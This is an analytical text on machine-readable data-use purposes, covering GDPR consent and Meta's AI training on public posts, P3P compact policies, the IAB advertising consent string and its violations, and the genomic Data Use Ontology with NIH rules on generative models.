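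These replies answer the claim that a developer can say nothing useful in advance, but they don't fully answer a harder problem, which is that the purpose is supposed to limit the data. Photographs of train passengers are relevant to counting them, but photographs of their homes are not. If the purpose is to answer questions on any subject, almost any text is relevant, including text that names the shopkeeper's street. Developers can still remove addresses as a safeguard, but the purpose gives them little reason to.

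### Meta and public posts

In June 2024 Meta emailed European users of Facebook and Instagram about a change to its privacy policy. Pesch (2025), a professor of data protection law, recounts in *AI hot mess* that the email was cryptic and that users had to follow its links to learn that Meta planned to use their content for AI without asking for consent. The campaign group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries. Meta then said it would train its Llama language models only on public content, and not on content from minors. It postponed the training after the Irish regulator, its lead supervisor in the EU, objected. The EDPB issued its opinion in response to that regulator's questions.

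In April 2025 Meta announced that on 27 May it would start training AI on adults' public posts and their interactions with Meta's AI. It relied on legitimate interests, a legal basis that allows processing without consent if a controller needs the data for a lawful interest and people's rights do not outweigh that interest. Users who did not want their data used had to object.

#### What the form let people refuse

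Meta's objection form, which Pesch reproduces as it stood in September 2025, covered public information, such as posts, photos, captions and comments, and the user's interactions with AI features. It covered a single purpose, to "develop and improve generative AI models for AI at Meta". On its own, that wording is close to an example that CNIL rejects as too vague, although Meta described its plans in more detail elsewhere.

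Users had to accept or refuse all uses together, even if they were happy for their posts to improve Instagram's own features but not to train Llama models that Meta releases for others to build on. An objection applied only to future use. Facebook users could instead keep posts out of the training set by making them non-public, and Instagram users could do so by making their accounts private, but either change also hid the posts from the public.

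The form did not protect people who appeared in somebody else's posts. If a neighbour posted a photo of a shopkeeper, only the neighbour could keep it out of training, by objecting or by making it private. Institutions with accounts, such as schools and clubs, could not object. Private messages stayed out of training unless someone in the chat shared them with Meta's AI. Pesch points out that a recipient could do this by having a voice message transcribed, without the sender knowing.

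#### The Cologne ruling

On 12 May 2025 the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training. It challenged only the use of public posts, not the use of what people typed to the AI. The court refused on 23 May. Because the proceedings were urgent, it reviewed the case quickly and accepted facts that were more likely true than not.

Meta told the court that it wanted to offer a conversational assistant that could answer questions in chats, help plan holidays, draft texts and reflect regional customs. The court found this interest clear and concrete enough. Because the association had not built its case on purpose limitation, the court said little about it, but remarked that developers could often still meet requirements of this kind while the model was in operation. This view is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires a specific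 purpose before collection.

The association also argued that Meta had to show that it needed each item of data. The court declined to impose requirements that no developer could meet, since the EDPB had accepted that legitimate interests can justify AI training. The court saw no equally suitable alternative to the public posts, partly because Meta needed them to adapt the model to the region.

The case depended largely on what users could have expected, which is also central to the compatibility test. The court decided that users should have expected AI training only on posts made from 26 June 2024, the start date Meta first announced. Using older posts went far beyond the general product improvement that users might have anticipated. The Hamburg data protection commissioner, who gave evidence, distinguished AI that improves an existing service from a standalone model open to everyone, but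 the objection form did not let users choose between them.

The court allowed Meta to use the older posts anyway. Users had about six weeks to object or make their posts private, and the court considered both options effective. It thought the intrusion was slight for people who appeared in others' posts and could do neither, because the posts were already public, Meta had removed some identifying details, and a fact that appears once in a huge dataset is unlikely to come out of the model unchanged.

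Sensitive data were a harder question, because the GDPR generally forbids processing data about health, political opinions and similar matters. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the court considered that users who publicly posted such facts about themselves had made them public. For facts about third parties, it held that the ban would have to be "activated" by a removal request from the person concerned. That person would first have to find out that the data were there. The court accepted that this point might have to be referred to the EU's highest court in the main proceedings.

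#### What followed

Meta started training on 27 May. That day, the Hamburg commissioner dropped the urgent procedure he had announced at the hearing, citing the Cologne ruling and the need for a consistent European position. In August the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein dismissed a similar application from a Dutch foundation because the matter was not urgent enough. Neither court decided in full proceedings whether Meta's purpose was specific enough. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) nonetheless considered the Cologne reasoning important for any company that wants to train AI on customer data.

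Pesch criticises the court for giving too much weight to a one-page press release that the Irish regulator issued the night before the hearing. In it, the regulator supported the training if Meta took certain measures, but cited no provision of the GDPR. Pesch also reports that Meta's statements about the facts did not meet the formal requirements for sworn evidence. Pesch's account of the hearing relies on two people who attended, one of them from the association's side.

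Breaching the GDPR's basic principles can cost a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Irish regulator has fined Facebook €1.2 billion over data transfers. Regulators can also demand internal records, which the newspaper cannot do. The Irish regulator let Meta begin training on people's posts and asked it to report in October 2025, months after the training began, on whether its safeguards worked.

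### Consent and the trained model

Consent is another legal basis. Under the GDPR, people must give it freely, for a specific purpose, knowing what they are agreeing to, and by a clear action. It has to be specific because the controller cannot learn what a person would accept from their agreement to an unknown use. If there are several purposes, people should be able to accept some and refuse others, which Meta's form did not allow.

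People can also withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, but the controller must stop processing the data and, if it has no other legal basis for keeping them, delete them on request. Deleting someone's data from a mailing list takes removing one row, but removing a person's records from a training set does not undo their effect on the parameters of a model already trained on them.

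Whether the developer must also change the model depends on whether it still contains personal data. The EDPB does not consider every trained model anonymous, since information can remain "absorbed" in the parameters. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the chance of extracting their data or obtaining it through ordinary queries is insignificant. The GDPR doesn't apply to an anonymous model, and withdrawal of consent doesn't affect it. If the model isn't anonymous, running it can itself be processing of the person's data, and the developer needs a legal basis for that too.

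A developer who relies on consent therefore needs good evidence that the model is anonymous, or a way to remove people's data from it by retraining or unlearning. In the Cologne case, Meta offered only to leave such data out of future training, saying that the information would gradually fade from its models.

This helps explain why developers prefer legitimate interests, which lets them use the data of people who don't respond. CNIL considers consent often the most suitable basis when a company collects data directly from people who can refuse without harm. For scraped data, it considers consent often impossible because the developer has no contact with the people concerned. Meta had contact with its users and could have asked for their consent.

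### Objecting by machine

Anyone whose data a company processes on the basis of legitimate interests can object under Article 21 of the GDPR, on grounds relating to their particular situation. The company must then stop processing the data unless it has compelling reasons that override the person's interests. Article 21(5) lets people using online services object "by automated means using technical specifications". A purpose signal could therefore express a legal objection if there were a specification that companies recognised, but the article does not name one.

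Such a specification would be hard to write for AI training. A browser can send an objection only to the sites its user visits. When a crawler copies the newspaper's article, the shopkeeper's browser is not involved, and the newspaper's server cannot send an objection on her behalf. She would need something like a registry, and the developer would need to match her entry to a name in the text without confusing her with someone else with the same name.

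A publisher's robots.txt ban can count in data protection law, and so indirectly protect the people whose data appears on its site. CNIL tells developers not to collect data from sites that oppose scraping through technical measures such as robots.txt. It also considers scraping such sites to be outside people's reasonable expectations, which weakens any claim to legitimate interests. This guidance concerns sites that refuse collection, so it is less clear that it applies to a site that lets crawlers fetch its pages and refuses only training.

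In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that includes changes to the GDPR. It would confirm that developers may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, unless people's interests override theirs or another law requires consent. People would get an unconditional right to object, without giving reasons. A recital lists possible safeguards, including respect for technical indications in a service that limit third parties' use of its data for AI development. That comes close to recognising the newspaper's training signal, but a recital guides how a law is interpreted and does not impose a duty.

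A separate article of the proposal would require websites to accept machine-readable consent and refusal sent automatically, for example by a browser. Makers of large browsers would have to provide the means to send these signals. Standards bodies would write the format, whereas the advertising industry designed its own existing consent string. News sites and other media services would not have to honour the signals.

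The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree to the proposal, and either can seek to change or remove these articles. In the Commission's text, the automated right to object covers only direct marketing. The shopkeeper could set her browser once to refuse marketing, but would still have to contact each AI developer to object to training.

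## Encoded purposes in web privacy: P3P and the advertising consent string

Software acted on coded purposes long before anyone proposed the Digital Omnibus. In April 2002 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, adopted the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) (Cover Pages, 2002). With P3P, a website declared what it did with visitors' data, and the visitor's browser compared the declaration with the visitor's settings. In 2018 the European advertising industry introduced a system that sends information the other way, with cookie banner software encoding the visitor's choices for advertisers to read.

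### P3P and its purposes

A site that used P3P published a full policy, a file that listed its practices in detail. It could also send a compact policy, a string of short codes, whenever its server set a cookie (a small piece of data that the browser stores and returns on later visits). Twelve of the codes named purposes, which Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, put into plain words along these lines:

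| Code | Purpose |
|---|---|
| CUR | Provide the service the visitor requested |
| ADM | Run the website and its systems |
| DEV | Research and development, with nothing connected to the visitor |
| TAI | Customize the site for the current visit only |
| PSA | Analysis linked to an ID code but not to a known person |
| PSD | Decisions based on an ID code, such as choosing ads from earlier clicks |
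| IVA | Analysis that uses information about a known person |
| IVD | Decisions about a known person, such as recommendations from past purchases |
| CON | Marketing by email, post or other means except telephone |
| TEL | Marketing by telephone |
| HIS | Historical preservation under a law or policy |
| OTP | Other uses, described in the site's written policy |

A letter after the purpose code showed what choice visitors had. The letter *a* meant that the purpose always applied, *i* that it applied only if the visitor opted in, and *o* that it applied unless the visitor opted out. TELo therefore meant that the site could use the data for sales calls to anyone who had not opted out. Other codes covered the kinds of data, who received them and how long the site kept them.

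Some of these purposes are hard to tell apart. A site that picks ads from a visitor's earlier clicks should declare PSD if it ties the clicks to an ID number, but IVD if it ties them to a known person. Many administrators confused such codes. In 12% of the compact policies that Leon and colleagues collected, the site declared IVA but no data that could identify a person. OTP was hardly a purpose, since it referred the browser to a written text.

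Microsoft's Internet Explorer, in versions 6 to 8, used the compact policies to filter cookies. By default, it rejected a third-party cookie (one from a company other than the site being visited) if the cookie came without a compact policy, or if the policy declared that the company collected identifying data without giving visitors a choice. If a site's own cookie came with a policy declaring the same practice, the browser kept it only until the end of the session. Advertisers could therefore keep their cookies by declaring a harmless policy.

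### What sites declared

In August 2010 Leon and colleagues visited 55,636 web addresses and collected compact policies from 33,139 sites. Their software looked for codes that P3P did not define, required codes that were missing, and codes that contradicted each other. It found errors in 11,176 policies, or 34%. Some domains host thousands of sites with the same faulty policy, so the rate was lower, 24%, when counted by domain. The software could not check whether a well-formed policy was true, so both percentages are lower bounds.

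Some errors were typos, such as OPT for OTP. But Leon and colleagues concluded that most came from administrators who wanted to stop Internet Explorer from blocking their cookies and did not consider whether the policy was accurate. Copied policies were strong evidence for this. The string CAO PSA OUR, which Microsoft's support site recommended as a fix for a cookie problem, appeared 2,756 times. It is invalid because it leaves out what data the site collects and how long it keeps them.

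A longer string, which a blogger had recommended as a way for a cookie to get past any privacy setting, appeared 4,360 times. It contains no formal error, so the 34% does not include it. Leon and colleagues looked for written privacy policies at 30 sites that used the string. They found policies at 15, and none of them matched it.

In 2009, facebook.com's entire compact policy was the word HONK. A year later, Amazon's was AMZN. Internet Explorer accepted Amazon's policy because the browser checked only for objectionable combinations of codes and ignored codes it did not recognise. It would have accepted 99% of the policies in the sample, including 98% of the invalid ones.

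Cranor (2002), a privacy researcher and co-author of the 2010 study, had anticipated this before P3P was final. Someone had proposed a compact policy that would pass Microsoft's filter but contain an extra code meaning, in effect, "just kidding". Cranor replied on a W3C mailing list that an unknown code does not change the meaning of the others, so the site would still be making a statement about its practices. Cranor added that many people expected the US Federal Trade Commission to treat such a statement as deceptive.

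By 2010 the commission had not acted against any company over a machine-readable policy. Leon and colleagues thought sites would make fewer errors if the browser rejected invalid policies, but might switch to errors that software could not detect. A filter can check the form of a declaration but cannot detect what the site does with the data.

### The purposes in the European framework

EU law requires websites to get consent before they use cookies for advertising. IAB Europe, the online advertising industry's trade association, published the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF) in April 2018 to standardize how websites collect that consent. When a reader opens a newspaper's website, a company called a consent management platform shows a banner and stores the reader's answers in a string of characters. Advertising companies, which the framework calls vendors, read the string before they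 process the reader's data. Each vendor has a number on a public list, where it declares its purposes for processing data.

The first version of the TCF had five purposes. Version 2.2, which IAB Europe introduced in 2023, has eleven (Morel, Santos and colleagues, 2026, *The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID*). Meta used the other legal basis in the table, legitimate interest, for public posts.

| No. | Purpose | Legal basis the framework accepts |
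|---|---|---|
| 1 | Store and/or access information on a device | Consent |
| 2 | Use limited data to select advertising | Consent or legitimate interest |
| 3 | Create profiles for personalised advertising | Consent |
| 4 | Use profiles to select personalised advertising | Consent |
| 5 | Create profiles to personalise content | Consent |
| 6 | Use profiles to select personalised content | Consent |
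| 7 | Measure advertising performance | Consent or legitimate interest |
| 8 | Measure content performance | Consent or legitimate interest |
| 9 | Understand audiences through statistics or combinations of data from different sources | Consent or legitimate interest |
| 10 | Develop and improve services | Consent or legitimate interest |
| 11 | Use limited data to select content | Consent or legitimate interest |

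Vendors could originally rely on legitimate interest for every purpose. Version 2.1 ended this for purpose 1, and version 2.2 ended it for purposes 3 to 6. Morel and colleagues cite legal research for the view that purposes 2, 7, 8 and 9 need consent too.

The list separates building a profile from using it. If a reader opens several articles about camping, purpose 3 lets a vendor record an interest in camping, and purpose 4 lets it show the reader an advertisement for tents based on that record. A reader who refuses purpose 3 but accepts purpose 4 may still see the advertisement, because the vendor can use a profile it built on other websites. Few readers would work this out from a banner. Other purpose names are vague. "Develop and improve services" leaves unclear whether a vendor may train a model on the reader's clicks, and it resembles the wording about improving an AI system that CNIL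 rejects. The vagueness extends beyond the framework. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) cites an earlier study in which 61% of cookie banners used vague language.

### Reading a string

Matte, Bielova and Santos (2019), in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, give an example from version 1.1 of the framework, which they obtained on telerama.fr, a French magazine's website:

```
BOX5uluOX5uluCLAAAENB6-AAAAizAAA
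```

Each character stands for a number from 0 to 63, starting with A as 0, so it carries six bits. The fields follow one another without separators.

| Characters | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| B | Version of the format | 1 |
| OX5ulu | Time of creation | 27 November 2018, 17:24:14 |
| OX5ulu | Time of last update | The same |
| CL | Consent management platform | Number 139 |
| AA | Version of the platform's software | 0 |
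| A | Screen of the banner | 0 |
| EN | Language of the banner | English |
| B6 | Version of the vendor list | 122 |
| -AAA | Purposes | 1 to 5 allowed |
| AizAAA | Vendors | 1 to 556 allowed |

The platform is encoded as CL. C is 2 and L is 11, so the platform's number is 2 × 64 + 11 = 139. In the purposes field, the hyphen stands for 62, or 111110 in binary, and each 1 is a yes to one of the five purposes. The last field begins with the highest vendor number, 556. The digits after it set the answer for every vendor to yes and the number of exceptions to zero, so six characters record consent for 556 companies.

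The consent string lists permitted vendors and permitted purposes separately. A vendor must find its own number in the first list and each of its purposes in the second. With 5 purposes and 556 vendors, the string holds 561 answers, whereas a separate answer for each purpose of each vendor would take 2,780. A user therefore cannot use the string to let one company build a profile and another only measure advertisements.

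Version 2 added legal bases. The field list in docs.rs' *Struct lib_tcstring::TcModelV2* shows one set of purposes for consent and another for legitimate interest. The answer for purpose 7, measuring advertisements, can be no in the first set and yes in the second. A vendor that declared legitimate interest for that purpose may then keep measuring unless the user also objects. Google tells its advertising partners that it needs consent or legitimate interest for each purpose before it will work with them through the framework. Version 2.3, in force since March 2026, adds a list of the vendors that the banner disclosed to the user.

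### Whether the string matched the choice

In September 2019, Matte and colleagues crawled 22,949 European websites, excluding those whose robots.txt disallowed crawlers, and found 1,426 with a banner based on the framework. On 141 of these, or 10%, the string recorded consent before the visitor had clicked anything. They then examined 560 sites by hand and found that 38 offered no way to refuse. Among the 508 where they could compare choices, 236 had pre-selected some of the options, and 27 stored consent to all five purposes after an explicit refusal. The figure of 27 is cautious because it excludes 34 sites where only some purposes remained switched on and a vendor might have claimed legitimate interest. Of the 560 sites, 304, or 54%, had at least one suspected violation.

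Platforms could store the string in a cookie that all other platforms could read. Twenty sites recorded consent in this shared cookie after the visitor had refused, so unrelated sites could also read the false consent.

Morel and colleagues cite a 2023 study that analysed consent strings from 2,230 sites that used version 2.1. It found potential violations on only 1.3% of them, although most still claimed legitimate interest for personalisation. Bouhoula (2024) checked about 97,000 websites of all kinds, including many outside the framework, and found potential violations on 72.2%. This rate is much higher because Bouhoula compared sites' notices with the cookies they set, while the 2023 study decoded strings.

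Morel and colleagues studied the same gap in mobile apps. Of 4,482 popular Android apps, 576 used the framework, and only 15 of these failed to store a refusal. Yet 66.2% of the apps they analysed shared the phone's advertising ID, a unique number that advertisers use to recognise it, without consent, and 55.3% shared it before users had touched the banner. Google supplied the consent platform in about nine out of ten of these apps, with the purposes based on legitimate interest selected in advance.

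California law lets people refuse the sale of their data, and a browser can send that refusal to every site automatically. Websites are supposed to copy it into strings designed by IAB, the American counterpart of IAB Europe. For *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) crawled 7,896 popular sites in late 2025 to trace the signal from the browser to the advertiser. Of the 1,310 sites that offered the older string, 46.6% recorded the browser's refusal, as did 47.2% of the 1,092 that offered the newer one. An earlier study put the share for the newer string at 15% in April 2024.

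Far more refusals were lost after that point. In the crawl without an opt-out, 82.7% of advertisers never received either string from the sites that offered them. To separate the websites' mistakes from later ones, Aziz and Wilson inserted a correct refusal into every page. Even among the 20 busiest advertisers that received the strings, half got them in fewer than 10% of requests. Between 54% and 60% of sites loaded less advertising material after an opt-out, depending on the method, but almost none stopped loading it. Some of that traffic may be lawful, since California allows sites to share data with contractors that are barred from using it for their own business, but those contracts are private.

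Pressure from regulators has improved consent banners, though not necessarily how sites handle data. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries. Compliance, measured by whether banners offered a "reject all" button, rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024. The rise was clearly larger where authorities gave more guidance and took more enforcement action. Website owners drove most of it, and consent platforms contributed little. The replay caught only about half of the banners found by hand, so the trend is more reliable than the individual percentages.

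### Who answers for the string

In February 2022 the Belgian data protection authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 over version 2.0 of its framework and gave it two months to submit a plan for complying with the GDPR. *Joint Controllers, TC Strings, and OpenRTB*, a summary by the law firm Harbottle & Lewis, reports that the authority found IAB Europe did not adequately inform users of the purposes or of who received their data. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, reports that the authority also found the information insufficiently specific. The authority held that vendors could not rely on legitimate interest for targeted advertising, and that the framework lacked safeguards against manipulated consent signals, the problem Matte and colleagues had measured.

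Other authorities wanted changes to the draft. According to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's decision (2022), the Portuguese regulator objected that the draft did not order the immediate deletion of all data that companies had collected unlawfully. IAB Europe submitted its plan, which the Belgian authority approved in January 2023. IAB Europe's *FAQ TCF v2.2* (2023) links some of the changes in version 2.2 to that plan.

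IAB Europe appealed, arguing that it only wrote the rules and held no data about anyone. The Brussels appeal court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the string is personal data and whether IAB Europe is a controller, but did not ask about the clarity of the purposes.

The Court of Justice ruled on the consent string on 7 March 2024 in *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024), case C-604/22. It held that the string is personal data when somebody can link it to an identifier, such as the device's IP address, and so build a profile of the user. This applies even though IAB Europe cannot identify anyone itself, because it can ask its members for the linked data. A record of a refusal can therefore fall under the same law as the data it protects. The court also held that IAB Europe appears to be a joint controller, sharing responsibility with the framework's participants, subject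 to checks by the Belgian courts. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) attributes this to the association's binding technical rules.

The Brussels court ruled on 14 May 2025, and both sides claimed to have won. IAB Europe (2025) welcomed the annulment of the 2022 decision. Debusseré and Roex, who represented the complainants, wrote in *Facts about the Brussels Court of Appeal judgement of 14 May 2025* that the court had not annulled the decision and had merely corrected procedural defects. The regulator, the Belgian Data Protection Authority, reported in *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025) that the court had annulled the decision for procedural reasons but confirmed the infringements and the fine.

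The court held that IAB Europe shares responsibility for recording users' preferences, but not for what happens once the string is complete and companies use it in OpenRTB, the protocol through which they auction advertising space. A vendor that ignores the string is responsible for doing so. The finding that users were poorly informed about the purposes stands for version 2.0. The Brussels Court of Appeal (2025) noted that version 2.2 was not under review, so the judgment does not settle whether its eleven purposes are clear enough.

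### From cookies to AI signals

P3P failed because companies that wanted access described their own purposes, and Internet Explorer accepted cookies from those that gave the right description. AI companies also name their own crawlers. If a newspaper admits search crawlers and blocks training crawlers, an AI company gains by calling its crawler a search crawler, and the newspaper's server cannot verify the name, just as the browser could not verify PSA. The company loses this incentive when the newspaper itself writes "no training". But a site that republishes an article without permission can still declare that training is allowed, much as the shared cookie spread consent that nobody had given.

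Confusion between purposes also arises in AI data use. Creating a profile and using it are technically distinct, as are training a model and using it in an answer. But a person who permits only the use of a profile may not realise that one has already been created elsewhere. A newspaper that refuses training but allows AI answers is in a similar position if the model learned from republished copies of its articles.

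Intermediaries are likely to lose AI signals even more often than consent strings. Advertising has registered participants, a common format and software that exists only to relay the user's choice. IAB Europe's *Controls Catalogue TCFv2.2* provides for a suspension of at least four weeks, announced to the other participants, for companies that tamper with strings. No comparable system covers an article that passes from a partner site to a web archive and then to a dataset.

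The advertising signals had two advantages that AI signals lack. First, researchers could measure them, because strings, cookies and requests to advertisers pass through the user's own browser or phone. Researchers still could not see whether a vendor had stopped building profiles from data it already held, and AI training is equally hidden. Second, companies faced restrictions if they sent no signal. Internet Explorer blocked third-party cookies that came without a policy, and in Europe a vendor that relies on consent may not proceed without a consent signal. A crawler that finds no robots.txt rule about training faces no such restriction.

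P3P and the consent framework also differ in who wrote the vocabulary. The W3C wrote P3P's list, and sites chose what to declare from it. IAB Europe, which represents the companies that use the data, writes and updates the framework's policies. Its vocabulary allowed legitimate interest as a basis for personalised advertising until after a regulator had ruled against that basis. Publishers who write their own AI terms can leave out such a default, but AI companies do not have to accept a vocabulary they did not help to write. IAB Europe's purposes reached vendors across Europe partly because the vendors' own association wrote them.

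## Permitted uses of genomic data: the Data Use Ontology

Genomic archives store people's DNA sequences, often alongside details of their health, and release them only for uses those people have agreed to. A researcher who wants the data must state what they are for and gets nothing until a committee approves, whereas an advertiser that receives a consent string decides for itself whether to obey it. Since 2019 many archives have recorded the permitted uses in a shared set of codes, which software can compare with the codes on a request.

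### Free-text consent and the committees that read it

People who join a genetic study sign a consent form that sets out how researchers may later use their data. Traditionally, each study's form had its own wording, and anyone who wanted to reuse the data described the new project in their own words. A data access committee then compared the two texts by hand. Many of these committees consist of faculty members who do this work on top of a full-time job, according to *Ontology and automation*, a blog post from Terra, a cloud platform for biomedical research.

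The wording often leaves committees room to disagree. *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili and colleagues, 2021) reports that some committees took a ban on "commercial use" to exclude companies, while others took it to exclude commercial projects by anyone. Interpretations can also drift over the years from what participants originally agreed to. According to Terra's *Expediting scientific discovery by streamlining data access with DUOS*, committees tend to refuse access when the terms are unclear because members worry about liability.

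The workload is also growing. *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight* (Cabili, Lawson and colleagues, 2021) found an exponential rise in requests to the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), an archive run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

### The codes

The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), which sets international standards for sharing genomic data, approved the Data Use Ontology in January 2019. An ontology in this sense is a vocabulary with a hierarchy, so that software can work out that one term falls under another. Permission terms name the kind of research that participants allowed, and modifiers add conditions. These are the main ones, from the list published by the European Genome-phenome Archive in EGA's *Data Use Ontology*:

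| Code | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | Permission | Any research purpose |
| HMB | Permission | Health, medical or biomedical research, but not the study of population origins or ancestry |
| DS | Permission | Research related to a specified disease |
| POA | Permission | Only the study of population origins or ancestry |
| NPU | Modifier | Not-for-profit organisations only |
| NCU | Modifier | Not-for-profit use only |
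| NPUNCU | Modifier | Both of these limits together |
| NMDS | Modifier | No research to develop methods, such as software or algorithms |
| IRB | Modifier | The researcher must show approval from an ethics board |
| TS | Modifier | Use ends after a set number of months |

Each term also has a number, and its meaning never changes. An archive could describe a dataset like this:

```
DUO:0000007; MONDO:0011429
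DUO:0000046
```

The first line permits disease-specific research and gives the number for juvenile idiopathic arthritis in Mondo, a separate catalogue of diseases. The second limits the data to not-for-profit use.

The modifiers turn the dispute over "commercial use" into a choice between codes. Suppose a university laboratory analyses a dataset for a drug company's product, while a different company analyses it for a free public health report. NPU lets in the laboratory and keeps out the company, and NCU does the reverse. Once an archive has chosen a code, every committee can read it the same way, though the choice may not match what participants had in mind when they signed. (The NonCommercial condition in open licences raises a similar question.)

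GA4GH has deliberately kept the list short. It adds a term only if somebody can show a need for it, since a vocabulary that covered every combination of conditions would never stop growing. Some people with rare diseases objected that so few terms could not represent their diseases. Lawson and Cabili's team replied that general or health research already includes research on every rare disease. That is enough for participants who want more research on their disease, but those who want to allow only that research need the disease-specific code, which works only if the disease has an entry in the catalogue.

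### Matching a request to a dataset

The researcher describes the project with the same codes. A request matches if its purpose is the same as the dataset's permission or falls under it in the hierarchy, and if the project meets every modifier.

Suppose a team wants to find genetic variants that raise the risk of asthma. It codes its request as HMB (health research) and asks for a dataset coded GRU (general research). The request matches because health research is a subclass of general research. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022) uses this pair of codes to explain how the software reaches an approval. But a dataset that allows only melanoma research would not match a request for health research in general, because the project could also cover other diseases.

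Another team wants to reconstruct how people settled a group of islands. It codes its request as POA and asks for a dataset coded HMB. The request fails because the definition of health research excludes the study of ancestry.

The asthma team would probably estimate participants' ancestry as well. Some variants are more common in some populations for reasons unrelated to asthma, and a study that ignores this can mistake them for causes of the disease. Both teams may therefore run the same calculation on the same data, and their research questions alone determine which use is allowed. The codes can represent that difference, but the software accepts the researcher's description without checking it.

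### Testing the software against a committee

Cabili and colleagues tested this kind of matching with the Data Use Oversight System (DUOS), software from the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre. Of 123 statements of permitted use from datasets in the institute's repository, they could express 118 (96%) in the ontology's terms, along with all 52 research proposals. They then compared the software's decisions with those the data access committee had made by hand.

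Rahimzadeh and colleagues report that the two agreed on all 51 requests compared. The only failures came earlier, when five statements did not fit the codes.

Even if the 51 requests were typical, perfect agreement on them would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 6%. The datasets also all came from the institution that had built the software. People had already interpreted the prose, which is the hardest step for a committee, before the matching began. Comparing a permission with a request is simple logic once both are in code.

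Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues (2023) tested the translation on a larger scale in *Aligning NIH's existing data use restrictions to the GA4GH DUO standard*. They collected the statements of permitted use for about 3,600 groups of participants in dbGaP and mapped each by hand to the ontology. On the first pass, 91% fitted and about 5% were inconclusive. Five experts on data access, most of them chairs of NIH committees, reviewed the inconclusive statements, which raised the share that fitted to 93%. Another 3% fitted only in part. For example, the ontology has a code for "brain disease", but "brain health" is broader.

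The remaining 3% (112 groups) did not fit at all. In 41 of these, the statement named a research area such as ageing or smoking instead of a disease. In another 40 it named a loose family of disorders, such as addictive disorders, and in 16 it named a condition or trait, such as preterm birth. Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues don't plan to add terms for these, partly because many come from older consent forms that did not foresee wide sharing. The fit was worst in the archive's first five years.

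These results are good evidence that the purposes can be defined, at least for specialists. A leader of the group that maintains the ontology organised the mapping, so the exercise does not show how consistently ordinary depositors would choose codes. It also did not test decisions about access.

The software still only advises the committees. Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues plan to automate decisions in stages, starting with datasets open to general research, where a mistake is least likely to break a promise to participants. By December 2023 four NIH committees had tried DUOS, according to NHGRI, the NIH's genome institute. Among committee members elsewhere, surveyed in *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, 43% expected standard codes to make review faster and 43% expected them to make it more consistent. 86% saw a record-keeping benefit in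 software that supports the committee's work.

The ontology is widely used, though less widely than the total number of coded datasets suggests. By February 2021, archives had used it to code more than 200,000 datasets, but 203,900 of those belonged to a Japanese network that counts every sample as a dataset. The other archives had coded about 2,500.

### When the purpose is training a generative model

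Suppose a laboratory wants to train a model that generates realistic genomes of people with heart disease, so that others can test their methods on artificial data. It requests a dataset coded HMB. The ontology has no term for AI, so the request counts as health research and matches. If the dataset also carried NMDS, the request would probably fail, because that code forbids developing algorithms. But NMDS would also block the development of a statistical method that involves no AI. The codes don't cover whether the laboratory may publish the finished model.

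NIH dealt with that question outside the ontology, in its notice *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (28 March 2025). NIH's agreements with researchers already restricted "data derivatives", meaning data produced from the controlled datasets. The notice counts generative models, including their parameters, as data derivatives. Researchers may still train such models if NIH has approved the use, but they may share them only with collaborators who also have approved access to the data. They must not keep a model after the project closes, although they can apply to renew the project.

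NIH treats every generative model trained on controlled data as if it might contain that data, whereas the EDPB judges models case by case. NIH's approach is much easier to apply, but it also restricts models that reveal none of the data.

The notice also covers uses that don't involve training. Pasting controlled data into a public AI tool breaks the agreement because it shares the data with an outsider, regardless of what the tool's owner then does with the data.

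On 30 May 2025, NIH followed up with its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), in which it called the limits on sharing and keeping models a temporary pause. The agency was concerned that models could memorize and leak genomic data, and asked for ways to prevent this. In March 2026, the American Medical Informatics Association was still urging NIH to support AI development explicitly in its controlled archives, in comments on a wider draft policy (AMIA, 2026).

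GA4GH has not filled the gap in the ontology. Ontobee, a public catalogue of ontologies, still lists the release of 23 February 2021. In July 2024, none of the open requests for new terms on the project's GitHub page, run by EBISPOT, concerned AI. The alliance has since started a working group on AI. The group's plans that Estrin, a writer for the alliance, describes include standards and requirements for recording where data came from, but no new terms for permitted uses.

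A term for AI training would help mainly with future studies. *Rethinking scale in AI-driven genomic medicine* notes that people who consented to clinical sequencing were rarely asked about AI or model training. Adding the term to their data would mean guessing what they would have said. Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues see an ethical risk in reinterpreting a consent form after people have signed it, and recommend putting the codes into the form.

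### Why archives can rely on the codes

The codes work because they are part of a system that controls who gets the data. NIH knows who its users are, unlike a website dealing with crawlers. Under the NIH agreement in force since January 2025, the lead researcher must be a permanent senior employee of an institution, and an official with authority to bind the institution must sign the request. Staff and students working under the people named in the request are also covered, but collaborators elsewhere must apply separately. NIH's December 2025 draft policy (NIH, 2025) would not count an archive as controlled if it only registers users or gives them non-binding guidance.

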